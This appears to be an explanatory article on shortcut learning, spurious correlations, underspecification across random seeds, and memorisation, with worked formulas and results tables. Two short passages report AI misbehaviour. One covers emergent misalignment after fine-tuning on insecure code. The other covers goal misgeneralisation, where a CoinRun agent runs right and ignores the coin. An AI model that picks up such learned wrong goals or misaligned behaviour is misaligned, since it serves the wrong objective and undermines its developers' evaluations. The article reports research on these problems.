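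Another source of spurious patterns is confounding, where the feature and the label share a cause. In the pneumonia X-rays, the hospital was the shared cause of the metal token and the label.

A feature may also be an effect of what the model has to predict, as when a patient's prescriptions reveal the diagnosis. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a cause X₁ determines Y up to noise of variance σ², and Y determines X₂ up to noise of variance 1. If σ² is 10, the best predictor based on X₁ alone has a squared error of 10. Adding X₂ cuts the error to 0.91, and the best predictor puts a weight of 0.91 on X₂ and only 0.09 on X₁. If anything other than Y sets X₂ in deployment, the predictions will still change with X₂.

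Traces of the labelling process are similar effects. Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it, so ink in a photograph indicates that a doctor found the mole suspicious. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma-detecting network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. The researchers photographed 130 skin lesions (23 melanomas and 107 benign) before and after marking them with ink.

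| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | False alarms (of 107 benign lesions) |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Inked, then cropped to the lesion | 23 | 3 |

Because the lesions were the same, this is strong evidence that the network responded to the ink. The AUC, which depends only on how the network ranks the lesions, also fell from 0.969 to 0.922, so the ink changed some scores more than others. The evidence for why the network responded to ink is weaker. The study suggests that ink was more common in the melanoma images used for training, but says only that this "may have" caused the association. Cropped images also produced fewer false alarms than the ink-free ones, so other things around the lesion may have misled the network too.

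### When the core feature alone would be enough

In Colored MNIST, the digit matches the label only 75% of the time, so colour can improve predictions. In many tasks, however, the core feature fully determines the label, as a bird's body determines whether it is a waterbird. The conditional mutual information between background and label, given the bird, is then zero, and a predictor that ignores the background can be as accurate as any other. Networks often use the background anyway, so the reason must be how training selects one rule among the many that fit the data.

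A common explanation is that training favours simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested networks on images that combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 picture, where both halves predicted the label. The trained networks used only the digit, although a network trained on the pictures alone reached 95.4% accuracy. The paper also used an artificial dataset with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all fully predictive. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the AUC from 1.0 to 0.5, the level of guessing, while scrambling the 249 complex features left it unchanged.

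"Simple" is hard to define, though. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) separates a feature's *predictivity*, the fraction of examples in which it matches the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract and use it. Predictivity has an exact definition, but researchers have measured availability by the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary, by the size of the model needed to learn the feature, and in other ways. If "simple" just means "what networks learn first", then it is circular to say that networks learn a feature first because it is simple.

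Experiments that set availability by hand avoid this problem. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), the core feature matched the label 90% of the time and the shortcut feature 85%. Networks preferred the shortcut once the researchers made it 64 times as available on their scale. An image network also preferred a less predictive object that covered more pixels. However, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the label gets stronger, so availability and predictiveness are not fully separate.

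*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a two-layer network can learn a spurious pattern even with unlimited data. Each input is a list of d bits. The label depends on whether the first two bits differ (the XOR function), so neither bit alone predicts the label. The third bit matches the label in all but a small minority of examples, and the remaining bits are noise. The network trains on fresh examples at every step, so it cannot overfit to repeated ones.

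Because the third bit helps predict the label by itself, its weight grows exponentially from early in training. The network soon becomes confident on the majority examples, which then contribute little to learning, and there are too few minority examples to teach it XOR. As d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens with about as much data as the network would need to learn XOR if the third bit were uninformative. The proof requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero as d grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR but still keeps the spurious feature.

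In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) find that training on the whole dataset at each step favours shortcuts, while training on small random batches favours core features. This seems to be the opposite of LaBonte and Muthukumar's conclusion, but their proof uses very large batches, which behave much like the whole dataset, so the two results may be compatible. Li and colleagues' analysis assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the shortcut and core features. In their experiments with a version of Colored MNIST, the network learned colour quickly and the digit only later, and smaller batches reduced its reliance on colour.

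Whether more data helps in such cases depends on how often the shortcut fails in training. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels, which consists of a rule plus corrections for its mistakes. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while the core rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the core rule gives the shorter total description after about 1,900 examples. That number rises to about 11,000 if the shortcut is right 99% of the time, and if the shortcut is always right in training, the core rule never gives the shorter description. On a partly artificial benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that neural networks moved from simple to complex features in the same order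 as ideal compressors.

### Geometric and statistical skews

A model can learn a shortcut that is no simpler than the core feature. Nagarajan and colleagues studied tasks in which a linear rule based on the core features classifies every example correctly. The spurious feature, such as a green or yellow background, takes only two values, agrees with the label in most but not all training examples, and is unrelated to the core features within each class. They found two ways a linear classifier still comes to rely on the spurious feature.

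The *geometric skew* concerns the *max-margin classifier*, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct label. Gradient descent approaches this classifier if it runs long enough on data that a linear rule can separate. Nagarajan and colleagues observed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that larger training sets require larger weights, perhaps because larger sets contain more hard cases.

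Suppose the core weights need a length of 20 to classify the whole training set, but only 2 to classify the minority whose background disagrees with the label. The classifier can then put a weight of 1 on the background. On the majority, this supplies the entire required score of 1, provided the core weights don't reduce it. On the minority, the background lowers the score by 1, so the core weights must supply 2 instead of 1, which doubles their length to 4. The sum of squared weights is 4² + 1² = 17, compared with 20² = 400 for the core features alone. The max-margin classifier minimises this sum, so it uses the background.

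If r is the ratio of the two lengths (2/20 here) and the background is coded as +1 or −1, their theorem in simplified form bounds the background's weight by

$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_S\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1.$$

For r = 0.01 the weight is at least 0.8, so when the background flips, an example's score drops from 1 to −0.6 or lower and the classifier gets it wrong. For r = 0.9 the weight is at most 0.11. The skew should therefore fade if the minority grows large enough to include the hard cases too.

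The *statistical skew* comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time, and it depends only on proportions. Take the easiest possible task, in which the core feature equals the label and the background, again +1 or −1, agrees with it in a share p of examples. The loss on an example is $e^{-\text{score}}$. At the start all examples have the same loss, so the first update pushes the core weight up in proportion to 1 and the background weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.8 for p = 0.9. Later the minority examples, which have lower scores and therefore higher losses, push back. The two pushes balance when

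$$w_S=\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

or about 1.1 for p = 0.9. The background weight stays there while the core weight keeps growing, but only as fast as the logarithm of the training time. After 1,000 units of time the background's weight is 17% of the core feature's, and after a million it is still 8%. Extra data changes nothing here, because the calculation already uses the exact proportions of the population.

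At time 1,000 in this small task, the leftover weight causes errors only if the background becomes about six times as strong as it was in training. The weight matters more when the core evidence is weak. To isolate the effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a feature that disagreed. They duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new hard cases, so the geometry stayed the same, but networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature.

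### Where the definitions disagree

The condition from Tanaka and colleagues excludes some of these cases. If the core feature determines the label, no other feature can add information in training, so the background in the tasks just described would not count as spurious, however much a model relied on it. Colour in Colored MNIST also fails the condition, because it still predicts the label in the test environment, but in reverse. Both features are spurious under the broader definition introduced earlier, which requires only that a feature predict the label differently in deployment.

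Other recent definitions are based on the training data or on the model's behaviour. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, counts any attribute that changes the probability of some label in the training data, then checks separately which of these the model uses. This definition doesn't require knowledge of the deployment population, but core features also meet it, so a person still has to separate them from the shortcuts. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that follow instructions, defines a shortcut as the robot's reliance on an irrelevant visual cue instead of the instruction that accompanied it in training.

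Two surveys disagree about how strongly a spurious feature can correlate with the label. *The Clever Hans Mirage* defines a spurious attribute as one that is not predictive of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues that a spurious feature can match the label perfectly, and that which features are spurious depends on the task. For example, in a photo of a bird, the background would be relevant and the bird spurious if the task were to classify habitats.

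Li and colleagues require a core feature to always match the label, which the digit in Colored MNIST doesn't do. They call one feature a shortcut relative to another if the model wrongly relies on it more when the two conflict. They prove that, whenever a core feature exists, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut. A model that errs only because it memorised its sample would therefore have one too, so their definition doesn't distinguish overfitting from learning a pattern that fails elsewhere.

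Definitions based on deployment keep that distinction, but they require someone to specify the deployment population. Bell and Wang point out that if a correlation had to hold in every possible distribution, all correlations would be spurious. Even when the population is known, the feature that visibly changes may not be the one that predicts the label. In another experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues, most training photographs of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one, with no correlation between tint and label. Accuracy fell by at least 20% when all the test photographs were greenish. The researchers traced the drop to a correlation between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels, which no viewer would notice.

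## Why can equally accurate models behave differently after deployment?

A rule that uses a spurious feature can test as well as one that doesn't, as with the birds and their backgrounds. When that happens, the training objective doesn't determine which rule an engineer gets. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this *underspecification*, meaning that one training procedure can return many models that test equally well but behave differently elsewhere.

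A failure is *structural* when the best predictor for the training population has to use a spurious feature, as in Colored MNIST. Every well-trained model should then fail in the same way, because they all approach the same predictor. With underspecification, by contrast, two models may fail differently even if they differ only in their *random seed*, the number that starts the random-number generator and so determines things like the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

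Giving up the spurious feature lowers accuracy in the training population in the structural case, but doesn't necessarily do so in cases of underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues found that a model predicting kidney injury from hospital records relied partly on the time of day. A version trained without timestamps did just as well on the ordinary test set, so timestamps weren't necessary for that level of accuracy.

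### One growth rate, many epidemics

Underspecification doesn't require a neural network, or even noisy data. In a standard model of epidemics, each infected person infects β others a day while nearly everybody is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, the number of infected people I therefore follows

$$\frac{dI}{dt}\approx\left(\beta-\frac{1}{D}\right)I,$$

so early case counts fix the growth rate β − 1/D but neither β nor D.

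A growth rate of 0.2 a day, which doubles cases every three and a half days, fits both a disease with β = 1.2 that lasts one day and a disease with β = 0.25 that lasts twenty days. At the peak, about 1.5% of the population is ill in the first epidemic and 48% in the second.

D'Amour and colleagues generated data from this model and fitted β and D to the early infections. The fits matched the observations equally well but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart, depending on the value of D at which the fitting started. More precise counts from the same weeks would hardly help. Epidemiologists solve the problem with outside information, such as studies of how the virus develops in patients.

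### The retraining test

Nobody can list all the equally good versions of a large network, so D'Amour and colleagues sample a few. They retrain the model several times, changing only something arbitrary such as the random seed, and confirm that the resulting versions score nearly the same on the ordinary test set. Then they run each version through *stress tests*, which are evaluations designed to check behaviour that a random test set does not. A stress test may score subgroups separately, use data from a different distribution, or edit individual inputs to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

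If the copies' stress-test scores differ, the researchers compare the spread in those scores with the spread in ordinary accuracy. They also check whether ordinary accuracy predicts the stress-test score, using a rank correlation that is 1 if both scores put the models in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. If the correlation were high, an engineer could choose a copy by its ordinary accuracy alone. The researchers also test whether the differences are systematic or due to chance in a finite set of test examples.

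In one case, D'Amour and colleagues studied polygenic risk scores, which are typically linear models that predict a trait from many genetic variants. Some variants almost always occur together, so researchers keep one representative from each such cluster. The team built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with different representatives, using data on British participants in the UK Biobank. The scores were about equally accurate for other British participants, but their accuracy varied far more for non-British ones. The rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135. Representatives picked by a standard software tool did slightly better than random ones in the British group and no better in the non-British group.

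The researchers also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on another image collection. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. ObjectNet contains pictures of everyday objects in varied settings, and the other stress tests use heavily distorted ImageNet pictures.

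| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy on the distorted images had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the best and worst of 50 copies of the model would typically be about 11 points apart. On ordinary images, the gap would be about half a point. The correlations between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on distorted ones were too weak to distinguish from zero.

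In the same table, pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by an average of 56 points. Most of that drop was common to every copy, so differences in seed don't explain it. Underspecification accounts only for the differences between copies. D'Amour and colleagues say that their method underestimates the problem, because engineers also make arbitrary choices about the optimiser, the batch size and much else. They conjecture that varying these as well would reveal a far larger set of equally accurate models.

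### Real differences and lucky scores

D'Amour and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the small differences between the copies of ResNet-50 on ObjectNet. If errors had fallen at random among the copies, a spread as large as the observed one would have been very unlikely on ObjectNet (p = 0.002) but unremarkable on ordinary ImageNet (p = 0.203).

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, gives a way to measure the real differences. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of training runs that get test example i wrong. If errors on different examples are independent across runs, accuracy on n examples will vary between runs with variance

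$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i),$$

even if all the models are equally good. Subtracting this from the observed variance, and multiplying by n/(n − 1), gives an unbiased estimate of how much the models' true accuracy varies.

For 1,000 copies of a smaller ResNet, the true standard deviation was 0.034 points on ImageNet and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, one of three shifted test sets. Jordan also split the CIFAR-10 test set in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. Retraining many times and keeping the copy with the best test score would therefore have barely improved accuracy, even though the copies can differ much more on a shifted population.

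D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. The new camera's test set had only 287 examples, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary set. Small samples make scores vary more by chance, but the difference in spread remained after the researchers allowed for sample size (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had similar calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual rates of disease) on each type of camera in the training data, but clearly different calibration on the new one.

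The evidence from ten copies of a skin-condition classifier is weaker. The copies differed more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall, but only one of the four types tested showed more variation than sampling noise would easily explain (p = 0.03).

### Fine-tuned language models

Language models are usually *pretrained* on a large body of text and then *fine-tuned* on a narrower task, and the random seed can affect the model at both stages. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in them ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

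Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found larger effects in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They fine-tuned a speech recogniser built on a language model with six random seeds. On new recordings from the training source, the six models' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a different collection of speech, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model that was most accurate on the first set was the least accurate. With a model four times the size and three seeds, the differences were up to 0.06 and 2.66 points respectively. Training on more, and more varied, data reduced but did not eliminate the seed's effect on error gaps between demographic groups, and extra passes over the same data did not reduce it.

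In some tasks, a model learns one of two rules depending on its random seed. For example, a model can turn "the bird can sing" into a question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one, with the same result. For "the bird that can sing will fly", only moving the main auxiliary gives a grammatical question. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small language models trained on data that fit both rules, with 80 seeds for each mix of data. For several mixes, the models scored near 0% or near 100% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, so an average score of 60% would describe almost none of them.

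Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, traced such differences to pretraining. They pretrained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the cities' coordinates. The models' final losses were all within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining four cities, either all in the Americas or all outside them.

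The median model was right on 89% of new examples of this kind, but when a question mixed the two groups of cities, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Choosing by pretraining loss would not have helped much, since only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that did best on mixed questions. For most of the re-tested models, changing the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than changing the pretraining seed.

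The researchers then trained two poor models to imitate the internal representations of one of the best, which raised their accuracy on mixed questions to 27% and 28%. Training them to imitate its outputs instead had no such effect. This is good evidence that the models' internal maps of the cities caused the difference, although Yang and Park could not identify which property of a map matters.

They found a similar spread in Pythia, a family of public language models with ten pretraining seeds per size. On questions that require combining two separately learned facts, accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 21% to 32% for the smaller size they tested and from 30% to 54% for the larger. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty Pythia pretraining runs, found that accuracy on standard benchmarks was generally consistent across seeds. The study's two outlier runs were both of the larger size, so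 they may account for some of that size's wider range.

Some variation between seeds shows up in the main score and so is not underspecification. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tunings of a 35-billion-parameter model, with different seeds, that scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on average. The seed mattered more than any change of data or method the researchers tried, but anyone who checked the main score would have rejected the second run.

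Seeds can also change the results of safety tests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning made every model more harmful than its base version, but in the most extreme case the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code leads to bad behaviour in unrelated areas. Only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently across seeds, so a single fine-tuning run could easily have given the wrong impression of the other 10.

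### When every seed learns the same wrong rule

The retraining test can detect underspecification but cannot rule it out, because the training procedure may produce the same rule every time. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

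When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation* because the agent kept its skills but used them for the wrong goal. In another test, they made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time.

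This failure can be hard to detect from the score alone, because an agent running to the right picks up many coins by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at staying alive.

An agent that went for the coin would have earned the same full reward in every training level as one that ran to the right, so the task was underspecified. Yet Langosco and colleagues saw the agent run right with several seeds, probably because this was easier to learn, much as the networks in the previous section preferred simple features. An engineer who retrained the agent would have found little disagreement between seeds and might have wrongly concluded that the failure was structural.

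Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent miss the moved coin much less often, and a larger share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. A maze task needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, and it kept heading for the corner until they varied the cheese's position over quite a large region.

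*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that a few informative levels may not be enough. Suppose total reward per level lies between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in a share α of training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most α in average reward. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with this agent. For example, if informative levels make up 1% of training, an agent within 0.01 of the best possible average could still have the wrong goal. The theorem shows only that such an agent can meet the stopping criterion. How often training produces one depends on which goal is easier to learn.

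## Can fitting noise cause failure under shift?

A model can both overfit and rely on a shortcut, and each problem can make the other worse. A network may use a shortcut for most of its training examples and memorise the few that contradict it. Its training error is then zero and its average test error is low, but it fails on new examples that contradict the shortcut. Fitting wrong labels can also make a model vulnerable to changes in the data that would otherwise have been harmless.

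### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The standard test case for memorised exceptions is Waterbirds, a dataset from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues' *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The smallest of the four combinations of bird and background, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

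*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Average accuracy can hide a failure in a small group. For example, misclassifying every waterbird on land would lower average accuracy by only 1.2 points.

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 until it classified every training image correctly. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3% (weighting each group by its share of the training set), but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. They found the same pattern on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people were men. Worst-group accuracy there was 99.9% on the training set and 41.1% on the test set.

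The 40% error on Waterbirds can count as either kind of failure. In the pooled training population, the generalisation gap is only 2.7 points. If people used the model only on waterbirds on land, the usual worst group, the other 37.3 points would count as the effect of the shift. But if we treat that group as its own population, nothing has shifted, and all 40 points are a generalisation gap.

### Why large models memorise the exceptions

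An obvious response is to give errors in small groups more weight in training, so that all groups count equally. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested how well this works for models of different sizes. For CelebA, they varied the width of a small ResNet from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they fitted a logistic regression to between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of image features from a fixed, pretrained network.

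| Dataset and model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, large enough to fit everything | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random combinations | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, large enough to fit everything | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Larger models had lower average test error on both datasets but higher error on the worst group. A small model cannot memorise the heavily weighted exceptions, so it has to find features that work in every group. A large model can fit every example whichever features it uses, so the example weights stop affecting what it learns. This holds exactly for linear models, where training approaches the same max-margin classifier with or without the weights.

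Sagawa and colleagues suggest that, among models that fit the training data perfectly, training favours the one that memorises the fewest examples. One of their simulations had 3,000 training examples, and the spurious features pointed to the wrong label in 10% of them. A model that used those features as a shortcut would have to memorise about 300 examples. The core features were so noisy that even the best rule based on them would get about 16% wrong, leaving roughly 480 examples to memorise, more than the shortcut requires.

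When the groups were equal in size, a model using the shortcut would have had to memorise 1,500 examples, and large models did better on the worst group than small ones. The same happened when the groups stayed unequal but noise replaced the spurious features. Increasing model size was harmful only in combination with a strong spurious correlation.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, trained models on artificial data with and without random features unique to each example, which made memorisation possible. In both versions, a core feature always predicted the label, while a spurious feature matched the label 90% of the time but was easier to learn. Without the random features, the model learned the spurious feature first, then had to use the core feature to fit the remaining 10%, and it did well on new examples whether or not the spurious feature matched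 the label. With the random features, it memorised the 10% and failed on new examples where the spurious feature didn't match.

They also proved a version of this for linear models. Without random features, accuracy on new examples approaches 100% as the training set grows. With enough random features and a spurious feature that is learned fast enough, the model's answers tend to follow the spurious feature.

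Bayat and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations cause poor generalisation when combined with memorisation, but do not always cause it alone. This conclusion depends on the core feature being sufficient to predict the label. In Colored MNIST the digit is not sufficient, and even a model that memorises nothing does best on the training distribution by following colour.

There is some evidence that real networks memorise exceptions. For training images in Waterbirds, Bayat and colleagues estimated how much the probability of the correct label would drop if the image were left out of training. The drop was larger for minority groups. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that disturbing certain neurons cut accuracy substantially on minority groups but barely affected the majority. Neither finding shows that memorisation caused the poor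 test accuracy on minority groups, since a model's prediction for a rare example may depend more on having trained on that example even without a shortcut.

### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

A model can also fail under shift because of *nuisance features*, which are unrelated to the label. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually have higher out-of-distribution accuracy too. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed that this relationship can reverse if models use nuisance features to fit wrong labels.

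Consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers according to the sign of the total score. The core features cannot explain a wrong label, so the classifier fits it through the accidental values of nuisance features in that example. Suppose it ends up with weights of size τ on k nuisance features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation s. On new examples from the training population, their contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by only

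$$\tau s\sqrt{k}.$$

Now suppose that in deployment each nuisance feature moves by γ in the direction that lowers the score. These changes all add up, so the score falls by

$$\tau\gamma k.$$

With 100 weights of size 0.1, s = 0.32 and γ = 0.25, the typical change in the training population is 0.32, but the shift lowers the score by 2.5. A typical change would not flip an example with a score of 2, but the shift takes it to −0.5, so the model misclassifies it. Examples with negative scores stay negative, so a shift like this harms only one of the two classes.

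The theorem allows the weights to vary in size between τ and M, and the shift in each feature to vary independently around its mean with a spread of σ. The mean shift must oppose the weights by at least γ on average (giving larger weights more influence). If an example's score is positive but no higher than C, and C is below τγk, the shift makes the score zero or negative with probability at least

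$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{k(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

When a model fits noisy labels, more training data can make it less accurate under shift. Sanyal and colleagues simulated data with one informative feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels. Larger training sets improved in-distribution accuracy because the model learned the informative feature better. But larger sets also contained more wrong labels, which led the model to put weight on more nuisance features, and to make those weights larger, and out-of-distribution accuracy fell. With clean labels, both accuracies rose as the training set grew.

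However, the researchers chose the simulated shift after training so that it moved every nuisance feature against the sign of its weight. With random directions, the changes would mostly have cancelled, and the score in the example above would typically have moved by 0.25 instead of 2.5. The researchers argue that a shift is very unlikely to be exactly neutral and that a slight misalignment is enough. But with many nuisance features, a random shift will usually be close to neutral, and when the shift was close to neutral in their simulations, the two accuracies rose together. The theorem therefore shows that the failure is possible but does not show that it is common.

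Their experiment with satellite images is better evidence, because the shift was not tailored to the models. They trained about 400 networks to recognise types of site, such as military facilities, after planting a correlation between site type and world region. The out-of-distribution test images came from a later period.

| Training condition | Relation between in- and out-of-distribution accuracy |
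|---|---|
| 50% label noise, every label fitted | Negative |
| Clean labels, every label fitted | Positive |
| 50% label noise, not every label fitted | Positive, but weaker |
| 50% label noise, no planted correlation | Almost none |

The negative relation appeared only when label noise, a complete fit and a spurious correlation were all present. A noise rate of 50% is extreme, but in a version of Colored MNIST the relation was positive at 15% and negative at 20%.

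Wrong labels can also make a shortcut more attractive. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, explain this by counting examples to memorise. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, the core rule gets all of them right, and a shortcut gets 10 wrong. With clean labels, the shortcut has 10 more examples to memorise. If a random 25% of the labels are flipped, the core rule has to memorise 250 examples and the shortcut about 255, so the difference shrinks to 5. In general it is

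$$n(1-p)(1-2\eta),$$

where p is the share of examples in which the shortcut gives the true label and η is the share of labels flipped. If the core rule also needs larger weights than the shortcut, a small saving in memorisation may not be enough to make training prefer it. In a simulation with these numbers, flipping more labels raised the error on minority groups much more than on majority groups.

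The difference grows with n, so more data should favour the core rule, and in Qiao and Low's simulation more data reduced the error in all groups despite the noise. Sanyal and colleagues tested a different kind of shift, which can explain why their results seem to contradict this. Qiao and Low changed only how often the spurious feature agreed with the label. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulation, the nuisance features themselves shifted, so the weights that had fitted wrong labels directly caused errors.

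### Why larger pretrained models often do better

Larger models can memorise more, but *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) found that under ordinary training they did as well as or better than smaller ones on the worst group. This suggests that the capacity to memorise is not all that matters for robustness. The researchers varied the depth and width of several kinds of image and language model. Pretrained models improved with size on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, while models trained from scratch stayed about the same. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% less worst-group error than a pretrained ResNet-18.

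One difference is the training objective. In the 2020 experiments, increasing model size was harmful when Sagawa and colleagues gave small groups more weight. Under ordinary training, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every model size, so small models had no advantage over large ones.

The two studies also increased model size in different ways. The larger Waterbirds models in the 2020 experiments used more random combinations of the same image features, which gave them more capacity to memorise but no new information about birds. A larger pretrained network may have learned better features from its pretraining data, making the core feature easier to use. When Pham and colleagues repeated the random-combination experiment under ordinary training, the worst-group error on Waterbirds stayed around 50% for the largest models.

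A model's worst-group accuracy can improve without the model relying less on a shortcut. *AGRO* (2022) found that larger models and better pretraining raised both average and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI but left the gap between them unchanged.

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that larger pretrained models generally did better on the worst group after fine-tuning, but only with a suitable way of balancing the classes. Showing the model examples from the smaller class more often made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training runs on CelebA (about three times the usual length) and on a dataset of online comments. The researchers think the model overfitted to the few minority examples it kept seeing. Well-timed early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse.

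### Recognising a mixed case

Comparing training and test accuracy for each group can reveal memorised exceptions. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained three versions of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, all with ordinary, unweighted training.

| Version | Average, training | Worst group, training | Average, test | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained until it fitted every image | 100% | 100% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
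| Strong penalty on large weights | 97.6% | 35.7% | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Stopped after one pass through the data | 86.2% | 7.1% | 93.8% | 6.7% |

The model stopped early shows a shortcut without overfitting, since its worst-group accuracy is low in both training and testing. The fully trained model shows both. It fits every group in training, but has a large gap between training and test accuracy in a group that contradicts the spurious feature. There is no particular reason to expect overfitting alone to be concentrated in such groups.

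Preventing memorisation did not recover the 40 points. The penalty reduced the gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group from 40 points to 14, and early stopping almost eliminated it, but worst-group test accuracy fell in both cases. The gap shrank because the model, no longer memorising the exceptions, got them wrong in training too. The penalty did help when combined with training that focused on the worst group, giving a worst-group test accuracy of 84.6%.

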